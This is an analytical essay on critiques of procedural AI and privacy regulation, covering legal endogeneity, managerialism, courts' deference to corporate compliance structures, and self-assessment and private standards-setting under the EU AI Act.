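# Critiques of procedural AI regulation: legal endogeneity, managerialism and compliance theater

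## Procedural duties and how firms come to define them

Much of the law on artificial intelligence is procedural. It requires companies to assess the risks of their systems, keep records and publish a safety policy, but leaves them to judge how much risk is too much. According to a line of criticism that began in the American sociology of law, such duties tend to weaken because companies define them to suit themselves, usually as a set of policies, offices and forms, which regulators and judges come to accept as compliance after some years.

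The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the argument in her work on employment discrimination law. She called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that law takes its meaning from the practices of the organizations it governs. The legal scholars Ari Ezra Waldman and Julie Cohen applied related arguments to data privacy and the technology industry. They use the term managerialism for a style of government that relies on management techniques and private compliance work. Critics use the blunter label "compliance theater" for activity that makes a firm look careful without changing its conduct.

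### Procedure and substance

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 statute on AI, contains both substantive rules and procedural duties. A substantive rule forbids or requires a particular act or outcome. For example, the Act bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage, and a company that does this breaks the law no matter what process it followed. A procedural duty requires a process without fixing the result. Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must run a risk-management process in which it identifies and estimates hazards, takes measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies can complete every step, stop at different levels of risk, and both comply. For most high-risk systems, the company also checks its own compliance.

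Legislators have good reasons for writing law this way. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner argued in the early 1980s that modern societies had become too complex for legislatures to steer by direct command. He proposed "reflexive law", which shapes how an organization makes decisions but leaves the decisions to the organization. In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the idea a more practical form, which they called management-based regulation. Regulators can prescribe equipment or limit a measurable output such as emissions, but both options fail when firms differ greatly and the harm is expensive to measure. Regulators can then require each firm to study its own operations and plan for the risks it finds, as food-safety law does when it makes processors identify the points where contamination can enter. AI fits this description fairly well, because developers know more about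 their models than any agency does, the technology changes within months, and many of the harms are hard to measure in advance.

But the approach depends on someone outside the firm being able to tell a serious plan from a token one, and Edelman's work is about what happens when no outsider makes that distinction.

### One complaint, six stages

Virtually every company in the United States has a policy against discrimination, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) set out to explain how both could be true. She studied Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Title VII is in form a substantive rule, and Congress did not order employers to set up any procedures. Employers created those themselves. This is one reason the theory applies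 less directly to AI law, where legislatures often write the procedures into the law.

Waldman (2020) extends the theory to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* and breaks Edelman's account into six stages. *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case decided by a federal court in New York in 2000, helps illustrate them.

The sequence begins with ambiguous law. Title VII does not define discrimination, so it leaves much more to interpretation than a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and is closer to a duty to drive safely. It does not mention sexual harassment, and the Supreme Court did not settle until 1986, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*, that a hostile working environment can count as sex discrimination. The bank argued in its defense that the employee had not used its grievance procedure. The Court refused to treat the mere existence of a procedure as a shield, but it added that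 the bank's position would have been stronger if the procedure had done more to encourage victims to come forward.

Professionals then frame the law for their employers. Few executives read *Meritor*. Most hear about it from human resources managers, in-house counsel and consultants, who tend to present the law as a risk of being sued because their job is to protect the company. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Frank Dobbin's review of Edelman's book, adds that these advisers had reason to exaggerate the risk, since fear of lawsuits helped sell compliance programs.

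The advice leads to symbolic structures, Edelman's term for offices, policies and procedures that signal attention to the law. These structures spread as professionals copy one another. A symbolic structure may do good, and even a bare statement of policy can be a first step. It is "merely symbolic" when it does little to serve the law's purpose. Baccarat, the employer in the New York case, had an anti-harassment policy and a complaint procedure. Under the policy, an employee was to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who in this case was the man she accused, and the policy did not promise protection from retaliation.

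Once the structures exist, company staff recast the legal duty in terms of business aims such as efficiency and avoiding lawsuits, a process called managerialization. An employee with a complaint goes to a company officer and perhaps then to an internal panel, so the people who decide what counts as harassment and as proof all work for the company. They can end up treating a charge of sexism as a personality conflict.

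Employers also use these structures to defend against complaints. The Supreme Court made this much easier in 1998 with *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and a companion case, which turned the hint in *Meritor* into a formal defense. An employer can escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct such behavior and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The defense is not available if the supervisor used official power against the employee, for instance by firing her. The plaintiff in *Leopold* testified that she and several coworkers had been too frightened to complain inside the company. She went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, and her employer responded by pointing to its procedure. Many disputes end at this stage without a ruling because, on Edelman's evidence,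 employees' own lawyers often advise them to give up when the company can show that it has a program.

The last stage is deference by the courts. The judge in *Leopold* acknowledged the policy's two flaws, both of which EEOC guidelines advised against. But the judge set the guidelines aside as nonbinding, dismissed the testimony about fear as conclusory, and ruled for the company on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do." The New York court was satisfied that a procedure existed, although the Supreme Court had asked for one that worked. The justices did not accept the employer's procedure as enough in either *Meritor* or *Faragher*, and Boca Raton lost its case because it had never distributed its policy to the lifeguards who needed it.

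From there the process reinforces itself. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger had described this loop in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), in the case of grievance procedures. Professionals promoted the procedures as protection against liability, organizations adopted them partly on that advice, and courts adjusted their idea of fairness to include what organizations were doing. The advice began as something of a myth, but it became sound because so many organizations had followed it.

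In Edelman's account, the shared idea of what compliance looks like can change even while the statute stays as the legislature wrote it and the enforcers remain independent. This differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry lobbies for weak rules or fills the agency with its friends. Nor does the account require bad faith. A human resources manager may sincerely want a fair workplace and still treat a well-documented procedure as the way to get it, and a busy judge may sincerely take the procedure as a sign of a fair employer. Some actors do behave strategically. Dobbin notes that corporate defense lawyers settle cases that might set bad precedents and fight those that might set good ones. But the theory does not depend on such strategy, which makes the problem harder to cure, since replacing dishonest people with honest ones would not be enough.

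### What the judges wrote

Edelman's group tested the final stage most thoroughly. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned an organizational structure, such as a grievance procedure or an evaluation system, treated it as relevant to the discrimination claim, and deferred to it. Deferring meant inferring from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate. Relevance and deference both rose over the period. Deference was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory depended on something a judge cannot observe, such as an employer's motive.

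It was more common in cases about motive than in harassment cases, even though harassment is the area in which the Supreme Court had told judges to consider procedures. If judges had only been following doctrine, it should have been more common in harassment cases.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to examine whether judges' deference is associated with who wins. The researchers sampled every fiftieth district court and appeals court case in chronological order from the legal database Westlaw. Trained law students coded how each judge had treated 45 types of structure. The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the judge never considered whether the structure was adequate, called it adequate while reciting facts that showed otherwise, or admitted that it was inadequate but relied on it anyway. In a 1984 appeals case,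 the court held it against a worker dismissed by a hospital that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted that the hospital had carried out a reduction in force, although he was the only person it let go.

Plaintiffs won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. After controls for the type of plaintiff, court and claim, each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the plaintiff's odds of winning anything (a coefficient of −1.10 in log odds). A 50 percent chance of winning would fall to about 25 percent. Deference hurt plaintiffs almost as much as a finding that the structure was adequate (−1.19), and it was nearly twice as common. By 1999 it appeared in more than 35 percent of district court opinions, up from 20 to 30 percent in the 1970s and 1980s. In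 appeals court opinions, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent.

The association between deference to the employer's paperwork and defeat for the plaintiff was stronger among liberal judges, which does not fit the suspicion that conservative judges were using the paperwork to justify a result they wanted. Krieger and colleagues scored judges from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by the politics of the president and senators behind their appointment. Their coefficients imply that one act of deference cut the plaintiff's odds of winning by about 80 percent before a judge at −0.5, and by about half before a judge at +0.5. The larger cut is enough to eliminate the advantage a plaintiff otherwise had before the liberal judge. The suggested explanation is that liberal judges are more impressed by the trappings of due process.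 This evidence is weaker than the rest because the difference between liberal and conservative judges is barely statistically significant in the full sample and not significant in a subset of 450 opinions.

Written opinions have limits as evidence, and Krieger and colleagues acknowledge some of them. An opinion justifies a result but does not show how the judge reached it. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the complaint procedure only to make the ruling look solid. Krieger and colleagues reply that the effect remains when they compare opinions by the same judge. It also remains in that subset of 450, which covers employers' requests for judgment without trial in cases about motive. The rules forbid judges to draw inferences in the employer's favor when deciding these requests, so a judge would be unlikely to draw them on purpose.

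That reply helps, but a simpler problem remains. The coders judged deference from the same opinions that announced the winner, and a judge ruling for the employer has little reason to discuss flaws in its policy. Part of the association between deference and employer wins may therefore come from how judges write opinions. Krieger and colleagues answer that the direction of causation hardly matters, because precedents in which employers with policies win will teach other employers to adopt policies too. This is persuasive about what employers learn, but less so about who would have won without the deference. Experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and others, published in 2013, offer some independent support, although the participants were not judges. White and male participants who read about a company with diversity programs judged it fair to minorities and women even when the facts showed that it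 had treated them badly.

The sample also leaves out most complaints, which never produce an opinion. The researchers think this makes their estimates too low, because it excludes employees whom a procedure discouraged from suing. The sample ends in 1999, a year after *Faragher*, so it covers very little of the period in which employers had the formal defense.

Krieger and colleagues draw a strong conclusion against "new governance", a school of legal thought that wants courts and agencies to reward firms for designing their own compliance systems. Its proponents assume that courts can tell real compliance from cosmetic compliance, and Krieger and colleagues write that, on this evidence, federal courts apparently cannot. Their figures also support a milder reading. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and scrutinized 0.42. When they scrutinized a structure, they found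 it inadequate nearly half the time, and the plaintiff then almost always won something. In a 1986 case about a refused promotion, for instance, the court checked how a company had applied its rule against employing relatives, found that it had often ignored the rule for men, and ruled for the woman. The researchers counted even minimal analysis as scrutiny. Still, the problem was evidently how often judges failed to examine the structures, rather than an inability to find fault with them.

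### Structures that did something

The court studies did not measure what happened inside workplaces, so they do not show that the structures were useless. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) did measure this. It combined the yearly workforce reports that 708 private workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted which diversity program. It then compared each workplace with itself before and after adoption, so the results cannot be explained by some employers having always been fairer than others.

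The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed while a program was in place. A dash means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
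| Diversity ratings for managers | +6% | – | −8% |

Training and ratings, which try to correct the bias of individual managers, did little and sometimes backfired. Committees, staff and plans make a person or group answerable for progress, and all three raised diversity. They also improved other programs. Training was followed by gains for white women, and mentoring by gains for black women, only where someone had this responsibility. The changes are modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of managers. The method also cannot rule out that companies appoint committees when their leaders start to care about diversity, and that the leaders' new commitment produces the gains attributed to the committees.

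By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces ran diversity training, 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff. Training, which had the weakest results, was about twice as common as committees, which had the strongest, as Edelman's theory would predict. Dobbin writes in his review that symbolic measures survive because of "evidence that they work in court."

Affirmative action plans are hard to reconcile with a sweeping version of the critique, because they come close to a pure procedural duty. Under a federal order of 1971, companies with government contracts had to analyze their workforce every year, set goals and timetables, and put a named official with real authority in charge. (The duty ended in 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.) They did not have to reach the goals, and according to Kalev and colleagues virtually no employer ever did. The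 plans nevertheless increased diversity. The plans were also backed by enforcement, since the government could review a contractor's compliance, and such reviews were themselves followed by gains of about 8 percent in the odds for white women and for black men. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups. Earlier research that Kalev and colleagues cite found that contractors' advantage in hiring black workers shrank from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement.

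Scholars have since used legal endogeneity to study insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene, among other things. Dobbin, whose own findings complicate the theory, calls the evidence for it overwhelming. But the theory lacks a good account of its exceptions. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay in a symposium on Edelman's book, lists open questions that include when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. The workplace data suggest a partial answer to both. Procedures worked better when they made a particular person responsible for producing a result that outsiders could count, and better still when an outsider counted it.

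## Privacy compliance and the critique of managerialism

Data privacy has no measure comparable to the counts of managers that researchers could use to test diversity programs. Companies do not report how much they know about each user or what harm results, so regulators depend more on what companies write about themselves. In 2020 Waldman tried to explain why people seemed to be losing privacy while privacy law was growing stronger. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had taken effect in 2018, and California had also passed a broad privacy statute. Waldman argued that privacy law had entered the cycle Edelman described, and that audits, training sessions and paper trails were replacing protection.

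Waldman attended industry conferences, interviewed privacy officers, lawyers and engineers, surveyed the vendors that sell compliance products and studied demonstrations of their software. People tend to give interviewers flattering answers, so Waldman also joined professional webinars and read trade journals and law firms' blogs, where the same professionals talk to one another.

### Whose risk?

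Some of privacy law's central terms have little settled meaning. The GDPR requires companies to protect data "by design and by default." In 2014, an advisory group of European regulators had given a nearly circular explanation, that companies which put privacy at the forefront of product development would be well placed to respect privacy by design. The main federal privacy regulator in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It has accused several companies of failing to give "adequate" notice but has never defined the word. In 2009, it charged that the retailer Sears had disclosed only in a long, legalistic license agreement that its software would monitor customers' behavior. Other companies could learn from the case that such disclosure was inadequate, but not what adequate notice would require.

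Besides using vague terms, the GDPR requires companies to produce documents. They must keep records of how they process data and carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for the people whose data they use. But companies also have their own risk to manage, because breaking the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue.

Suppose an app records where its users go, which exposes them to stalkers and the company to a fine. The company has to collect less location data or delete it sooner to reduce the danger to users, but it may be able to reduce its own risk just by writing down a plausible reason for collecting the data. Either approach can produce a document called an impact assessment.

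The privacy professionals Waldman spoke to about this all knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to users. Even so, a deputy general counsel in Silicon Valley said that many of the programs he had seen focused more on fines, lawsuits and the embarrassment of testifying before Congress. A trade journal article on GDPR risk was mostly about how impact assessments could limit a company's exposure to penalties. Waldman grants that fear of a fine helps privacy staff get executives' attention, but it becomes a problem when avoiding the fine is the whole job. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

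### The assessment of Google

In 2011 Google settled FTC charges over Buzz, a social network it launched inside Gmail. The settlement order required the company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have a qualified, objective and independent outsider assess the program every two years. The assessor had to describe Google's privacy controls, judge whether they were adequate for a company of its size, explain how they met the order's requirements and certify that they were working. The FTC has little power to fine companies that are not already under an order, so it relies heavily on assessments like these.

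An assessment is weaker than an audit. An auditor examines evidence and reaches an independent conclusion, whereas an assessor can rely on management's own assertions, usually judged against goals that management has set. The first report on Google covered the six months to April 2012. The assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying "reasonably foreseeable, material risks, both internal and external," and cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The assessor also concluded, from management's description of the privacy program, that Google's controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. Both conclusions closely followed the wording of the FTC's order and relied on Google's own statements, although the FTC had asked for independent verification.

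Waldman worked from a redacted copy, so the assessor may have tested more than the public could see. But there is reason to doubt that the assessment was thorough. Less than two months after the report's date, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the same order. According to the FTC, Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, then did so, partly during the period that the assessor reviewed. A Stanford researcher had exposed the tracking. Still, the FTC did not treat a clean report as proof that Google had complied, which counts against the bleakest reading of the case.

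### What the interviews can show

Waldman asked thirteen compliance professionals whether they agreed with a New York risk executive who had said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us," and eleven did. This is good evidence that the defensive motive exists and that people in the trade readily recognize it, but poor evidence of how common it is. The sample was not random, since Waldman met many interviewees at conferences and found some through other interviewees. Even in a random sample, eleven out of thirteen would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent. The interviewees were also agreeing with someone else's statement, which is easier than volunteering the thought.

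A log kept for a company's own defense does not necessarily leave users worse off, because a company that expects to justify its data collection to an investigator may collect less. The interviews were not designed to test this, which would require comparing the products of companies that keep extensive records with those of companies that do not.

Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on broader evidence, from nearly four years of fieldwork that included watching design teams and reviewing companies' internal procedures. Waldman gives management a more active role than Edelman usually did. Executives move budgets away from privacy, isolate privacy staff in their own departments and keep them low in the hierarchy, so employees who sincerely care about privacy spend their days on notices and checklists and come to see this as the job. This explains how a company can employ many committed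 people without changing its products much. The evidence is still qualitative, and is stronger on how the process works than on how often it happens.

The evidence is thinnest on deference, the final stage of Edelman's cycle. Waldman points out that the FTC has measured companies' data security against industry standards, which lets the industry help set its own baseline. But in the case of the drug company Eli Lilly, the FTC used the industry standard to accuse the company of falling short. Waldman also cites an FTC complaint against the online retailer Toysmart that mentioned the company's privacy seal, but the seal did not stop the FTC from suing. In the employment cases, by contrast, employers' procedures helped them win.

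Waldman did not claim that the cycle was complete. The GDPR was two years old, courts had interpreted little of it, and Waldman thought lawmakers and regulators could still change course. The FTC had begun to do so. When it announced its 2019 settlement with Facebook, it said that assessors would have to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. But Waldman argued that assessors could still work entirely from documents that Facebook gave them.

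Legislatures may matter more than courts in privacy law. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman examined the privacy bills American lawmakers had introduced over about four years, including eleven in Congress and thirty-nine in the states. Most combined individual rights, such as the right to see one's data, with internal compliance duties. Waldman argues that people who complete impact assessments year after year come to equate privacy law with completing them, and that lawmakers then write that practice into statutes. A simpler explanation is that lawmakers copied the GDPR and the California statute. Waldman finds this incomplete because it does not explain why they preferred that model to others. Still, either explanation would account for the bills' similarity.

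### Cohen's political economy

Edelman traced the problem to organizations and professions, while Julie Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* (2019) looks for its cause in the economy and politics. Cohen studies informational capitalism, in which companies make money largely by collecting, processing and controlling information, much as industrial companies did by manufacturing goods. Law helped build this economy by defining property rights, granting companies immunity from some lawsuits, limiting official oversight and leaving whole fields to self-regulation.

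Cohen attributes these choices to neoliberalism, the political view that people do best under free markets, strong property rights and limited government. On this view, a good regulator is efficient and does not disturb innovation. As Waldman summarizes the argument, managerialism puts that preference into practice inside organizations. Staff at a managerial company ask how to prove compliance with the least disruption to production, and staff at a managerial agency accept industry "best practices" without asking whether they work.

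Edelman's theory explains why a company turns a legal duty into a form but says less about why the agency that receives the form is so weak. The FTC's history helps fill that gap. In 1980, after businesses had complained about the agency's activism, Congress made it much harder for the FTC to write general rules, and by Waldman's account the agency had not used the procedure for decades. It brought roughly ten privacy cases a year. An agency in that position may accept paperwork that its staff know is poor because they lack the means to look further.

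Managerialism in government also predates the internet. Boyd (2023) writes that Thorne Auchter, who ran the federal workplace safety agency under President Reagan, wanted the agency to be a friend and partner of business. The administration asked the Supreme Court to send a rule limiting cotton dust in textile mills back to the agency so that officials could weigh its costs against its benefits. The Court declined and upheld the rule.

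Neoliberalism is so broad a cause that its effect on privacy law is hard to test. Waldman counts twenty-seven references to the danger of stifling innovation by four industry representatives in one hour of a 2019 hearing in New York, which shows that the argument is popular but not how much it affects the law. The GDPR also fits the theory poorly, because it too relies on assessments, records and in-house officers, even though European legislators passed it to protect a fundamental right and backed it with heavy fines. *The Paranoid Style in Regulatory Reform* (Short 2012) traces American anxiety about a coercive state back to the country's founding. Neoliberalism may therefore have strengthened the preference for gentle regulation without creating it.

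Cohen and Waldman developed the idea further in a 2023 symposium. Scholars had been arguing about "new governance" for twenty-five years. Its supporters preferred guidance to formal rules and negotiation to lawsuits, and they wanted private partners to do more of the work. Critics called this an abdication of public responsibility. In *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement*, Cohen and Waldman (2023) contend that both camps overlooked the management techniques themselves and the assumptions behind them. They do not want simply to restore the older style of regulation, because its tools were made for the harms of an industrial society and are poorly suited to those of an informational one.

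Short's *Regulatory Managerialism as Gaslighting Government* (2023) examines what happens when agencies borrow techniques from business. The Regulatory Review's *Against Regulatory Gaslighting* (2024) summarizes the argument. Outsourcing can save a company money, but an agency still takes the blame if its contractor fails, so it has to monitor the contractor, and the monitoring uses up the savings. An agency must also serve everyone the statute covers, while a company can drop customers who are expensive to serve. Companies can treat failed experiments as part of innovation, but agencies get little forgiveness for failure, and politicians then cite the failures as proof that regulators are incompetent. Short's main illustration is the departure of more than 1,200 experts and scientists from the Environmental Protection Agency during Donald Trump's first presidency. That example shows the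 damage that political hostility can do to an agency, but it does not show that business techniques caused the agency to fail.

There is also a practical case for private help. *Reclaiming Regulatory Intermediation for the Public* warns that public values weaken when private bodies write standards and audit companies on the government's behalf, but it concedes that these bodies may let agencies do more than their own resources allow.

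### Two defenses of open-ended law

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who interviewed chief privacy officers at large companies, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about vague law. Many of the American officers described legal rules as a minimum and themselves as stewards of customers' data. Companies couldn't predict exactly what the FTC would punish next, so they needed a senior expert to anticipate it, which gave privacy officers influence. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared five countries and found the strongest corporate practices in the United States and Germany, where the law was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the law was more rule-bound, leaned toward routine compliance. If that is right, detailed rules can also produce box-checking.

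Their interviewees were recognized leaders in the field, describing their own work. Waldman also talked to engineers and found that many of them made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed first, whatever the privacy office intended. Both findings can be true, because a privacy officer can influence the chief executive and still have little effect on the product. The findings conflict more directly over what gives privacy officers power. One chief privacy officer told Waldman that specific rules would help, because an officer could then tell the executives that the company had no choice. Uncertainty may help an officer whose executives already fear the regulator, but otherwise a clear rule may be more useful.

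The legal scholar Margot Kaminski defends vague terms on different grounds. The GDPR's drafters expected regulators to give its broad standards specific content over time, through guidance and decisions, so a term that looks empty in the statute may be fairly clear when read with the guidance. Waldman answers that companies act first. While regulators investigate and courts deliberate, a company builds its reading of the law into its products, and competitors copy that reading.

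Facebook's advertising illustrates both points. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the company claimed that it could use people's data for personalized ads because the ads were part of its contract with them. The Irish regulator was inclined to accept this, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, overruled it in December 2022. In January 2023, the Irish regulator fined the company, by then called Meta, €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. Regulators eventually specified what the law required, as Kaminski expects, but by then the company had relied on its own interpretation for more than four years.

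### Compliance by software

The market for privacy software grew quickly once the GDPR was in place. The main professional association listed 51 vendors in 2017 and 192 in 2018. Some products generate policies and records from templates, and vendors advertise them as saving time on audit preparation. Waldman worries that such products reduce privacy to what a programmer can code. Software can record that someone completed an assessment much more easily than it can judge whether the company should have collected the data.

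Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that language models will bring the cost of compliance paperwork close to zero, since they can already summarize statutes, draft risk assessments and write technical documentation. He cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Ohm welcomes this because companies could no longer object to a new regulation on the ground that the paperwork is too expensive. He expects ambiguous rules to be hard to automate, and his claim does not cover the cost of changing a product or giving up a profitable practice, which is the cost that matters most to critics of symbolic compliance. A long, careful assessment used to be some evidence that people had spent time on the problem, but a regulator can infer very little from one that a model could have written in a minute.

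Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems change too often for human reviewers, whose findings may be out of date by the time they finish. They propose a program with two parts. An "Inspector" checks the system against the law and reports any violation, such as a training dataset with too many errors. A "Mechanic" then fixes the problem, for instance by cleaning the data or retraining the model. These steps repeat until the Inspector finds that the system complies.

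Such a program could answer part of Waldman's complaint, because the Mechanic changes the product as well as the compliance paperwork. Marino and Lane require the Inspector's data to be up to date, to cover everything relevant to the law, and to be verifiable when it comes from outsiders. They call verification without direct access an open problem. They consider a false finding of compliance the most serious error, because the Mechanic would then leave a real violation uncorrected.

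The Inspector can check whether logs exist or whether an error rate is below a limit. But when the law requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, someone must first turn "acceptable" into a test the Inspector can run, even if better data is available. If the company writes that test, it defines its own legal duty, as Edelman's personnel managers did, and the Mechanic will keep adjusting the system until it passes. Marino and Lane mention that an independent auditor or a regulator could operate the Inspector instead. That would provide an outside check, but the operator might not see enough of the system to tell the Mechanic what to fix.

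## Self-assessment and industry standards in AI law

The EU AI Act leaves the meaning of "acceptable" risk largely to the companies that sell AI systems and to private standards bodies. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is covered by the Act's main list of high-risk uses (Annex III), which also includes credit scoring, school admissions and parts of policing. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, so any account of how companies and regulators will behave under them is a prediction until then.

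### A hiring tool on its way to market

The seller, which the Act calls the provider, first decides whether its tool is high-risk at all. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already finished, detect departures from past decisions without replacing human review, or merely prepare for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a single format would probably qualify, but one that scores applicants probably would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU law includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. Many products fall between these two. Classification also depends on the tool's intended purpose, which is the purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's guidance.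 A company can therefore influence which rules apply by how it describes its product.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before selling the tool, register the tool in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. The original registration rules also called for a short public summary of the grounds for the exemption. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act to remove the summary, so the provider now only has to state in the registration which condition it relies on. A group representing job seekers could learn from the database that a company considers its tool "preparatory", but it would not find the company's reasons there.

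The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. It released draft guidelines in May. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

For a high-risk tool, Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the process. Suppose its tests show that the tool gives lower scores to people with career breaks, which affects more women than men. The provider must reduce the problem through design as far as is technically feasible and take other measures against what remains, such as warning employers. The Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between men's and women's scores when the tool goes on sale.

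During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* supported the Parliament's changes as a way to keep the burden on companies proportionate. The word would also have given courts a standard for reviewing a company's judgment, but the final text omits it. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes filling the gap with the industrial safety principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. An inspector could then ask whether the company had skipped a cheap improvement, which is easier to answer than whether a risk is acceptable in the abstract.

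Under Annex VI of the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The provider does not have to show the documentation to anyone outside the company before selling the tool.

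Article 43 applies this self-assessment procedure to every use in Annex III except biometrics, such as facial recognition. A biometrics provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has approved. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

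If the hiring tool's provider follows harmonised standards, it is legally presumed to have met the requirements they cover. In Edelman's account, deference to company procedures was the last stage of legal endogeneity, and American judges took decades to reach it. The AI Act includes a form of deference from the start. But a provider cannot write a harmonised standard alone, and an authority can still show that a tool breaks the law despite the presumption.

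### Who writes the standards

The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and the national bodies nominate experts to it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

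Only the national bodies vote on a standard, so that figure is not a voting majority. It is a better indication of who can afford to do the drafting. About 200 people registered for a four-day meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A large company can pay an engineer to attend such meetings for years, while a small charity has to raise the money. The company also benefits from learning early what the rules will be. The EU funds a few organizations to represent workers, consumers and small businesses, but these organizations can only comment, not vote.

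The committee's work is controversial partly because it is not purely technical. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job, and 50 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants meet its requirements. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants accepts 50 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older. To accept 40 percent of each, it must reject 10 qualified younger people and accept 10 unqualified older ones. An engineer can measure both kinds of unfairness but cannot calculate which one society should tolerate. If a standard limits either kind, a private committee has decided a question of equality. If the standard only requires providers to choose a suitable measure, they decide that question themselves.

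In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that under the Commission's first draft, standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do the real rule-making. They warned that using product standards to govern rights could put a "constitutional bomb" under the EU's system of product law. EU law limits how much discretion legislators can delegate to private bodies, and a court might let such bodies set standards for the strength of a toy's parts but not for discrimination.

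In *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress, and that it treats interference with a right as a risk to be managed. The right not to suffer discrimination does not ordinarily allow for an acceptable rate of violations. This objection is serious, though discrimination law already involves some weighing. In the EU, an employer may use a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group if the criterion is objectively justified. But a court decides whether the justification is sufficient, while under the AI Act the provider makes the first decision and may never have to defend it.

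*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with binding law and large fines on the outside and soft technical standards inside. Kaminski had defended the GDPR's vague terms, arguing that public regulators would give them content. The AI Act leaves much of that work to private bodies. Courts will also have fewer chances to correct those bodies, because the Act gives a rejected applicant few grounds to sue beyond a right to an explanation. Applicants can still rely on discrimination law and the GDPR, and Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act depends on such laws to protect individuals.

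Kaminski and Selbst also acknowledge that European standards bodies are under more public control than American ones. In a 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. The Commission can also reject a standard and write its own specifications. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will often do this to protect rights, since it has less incentive than the Court to insist on them.

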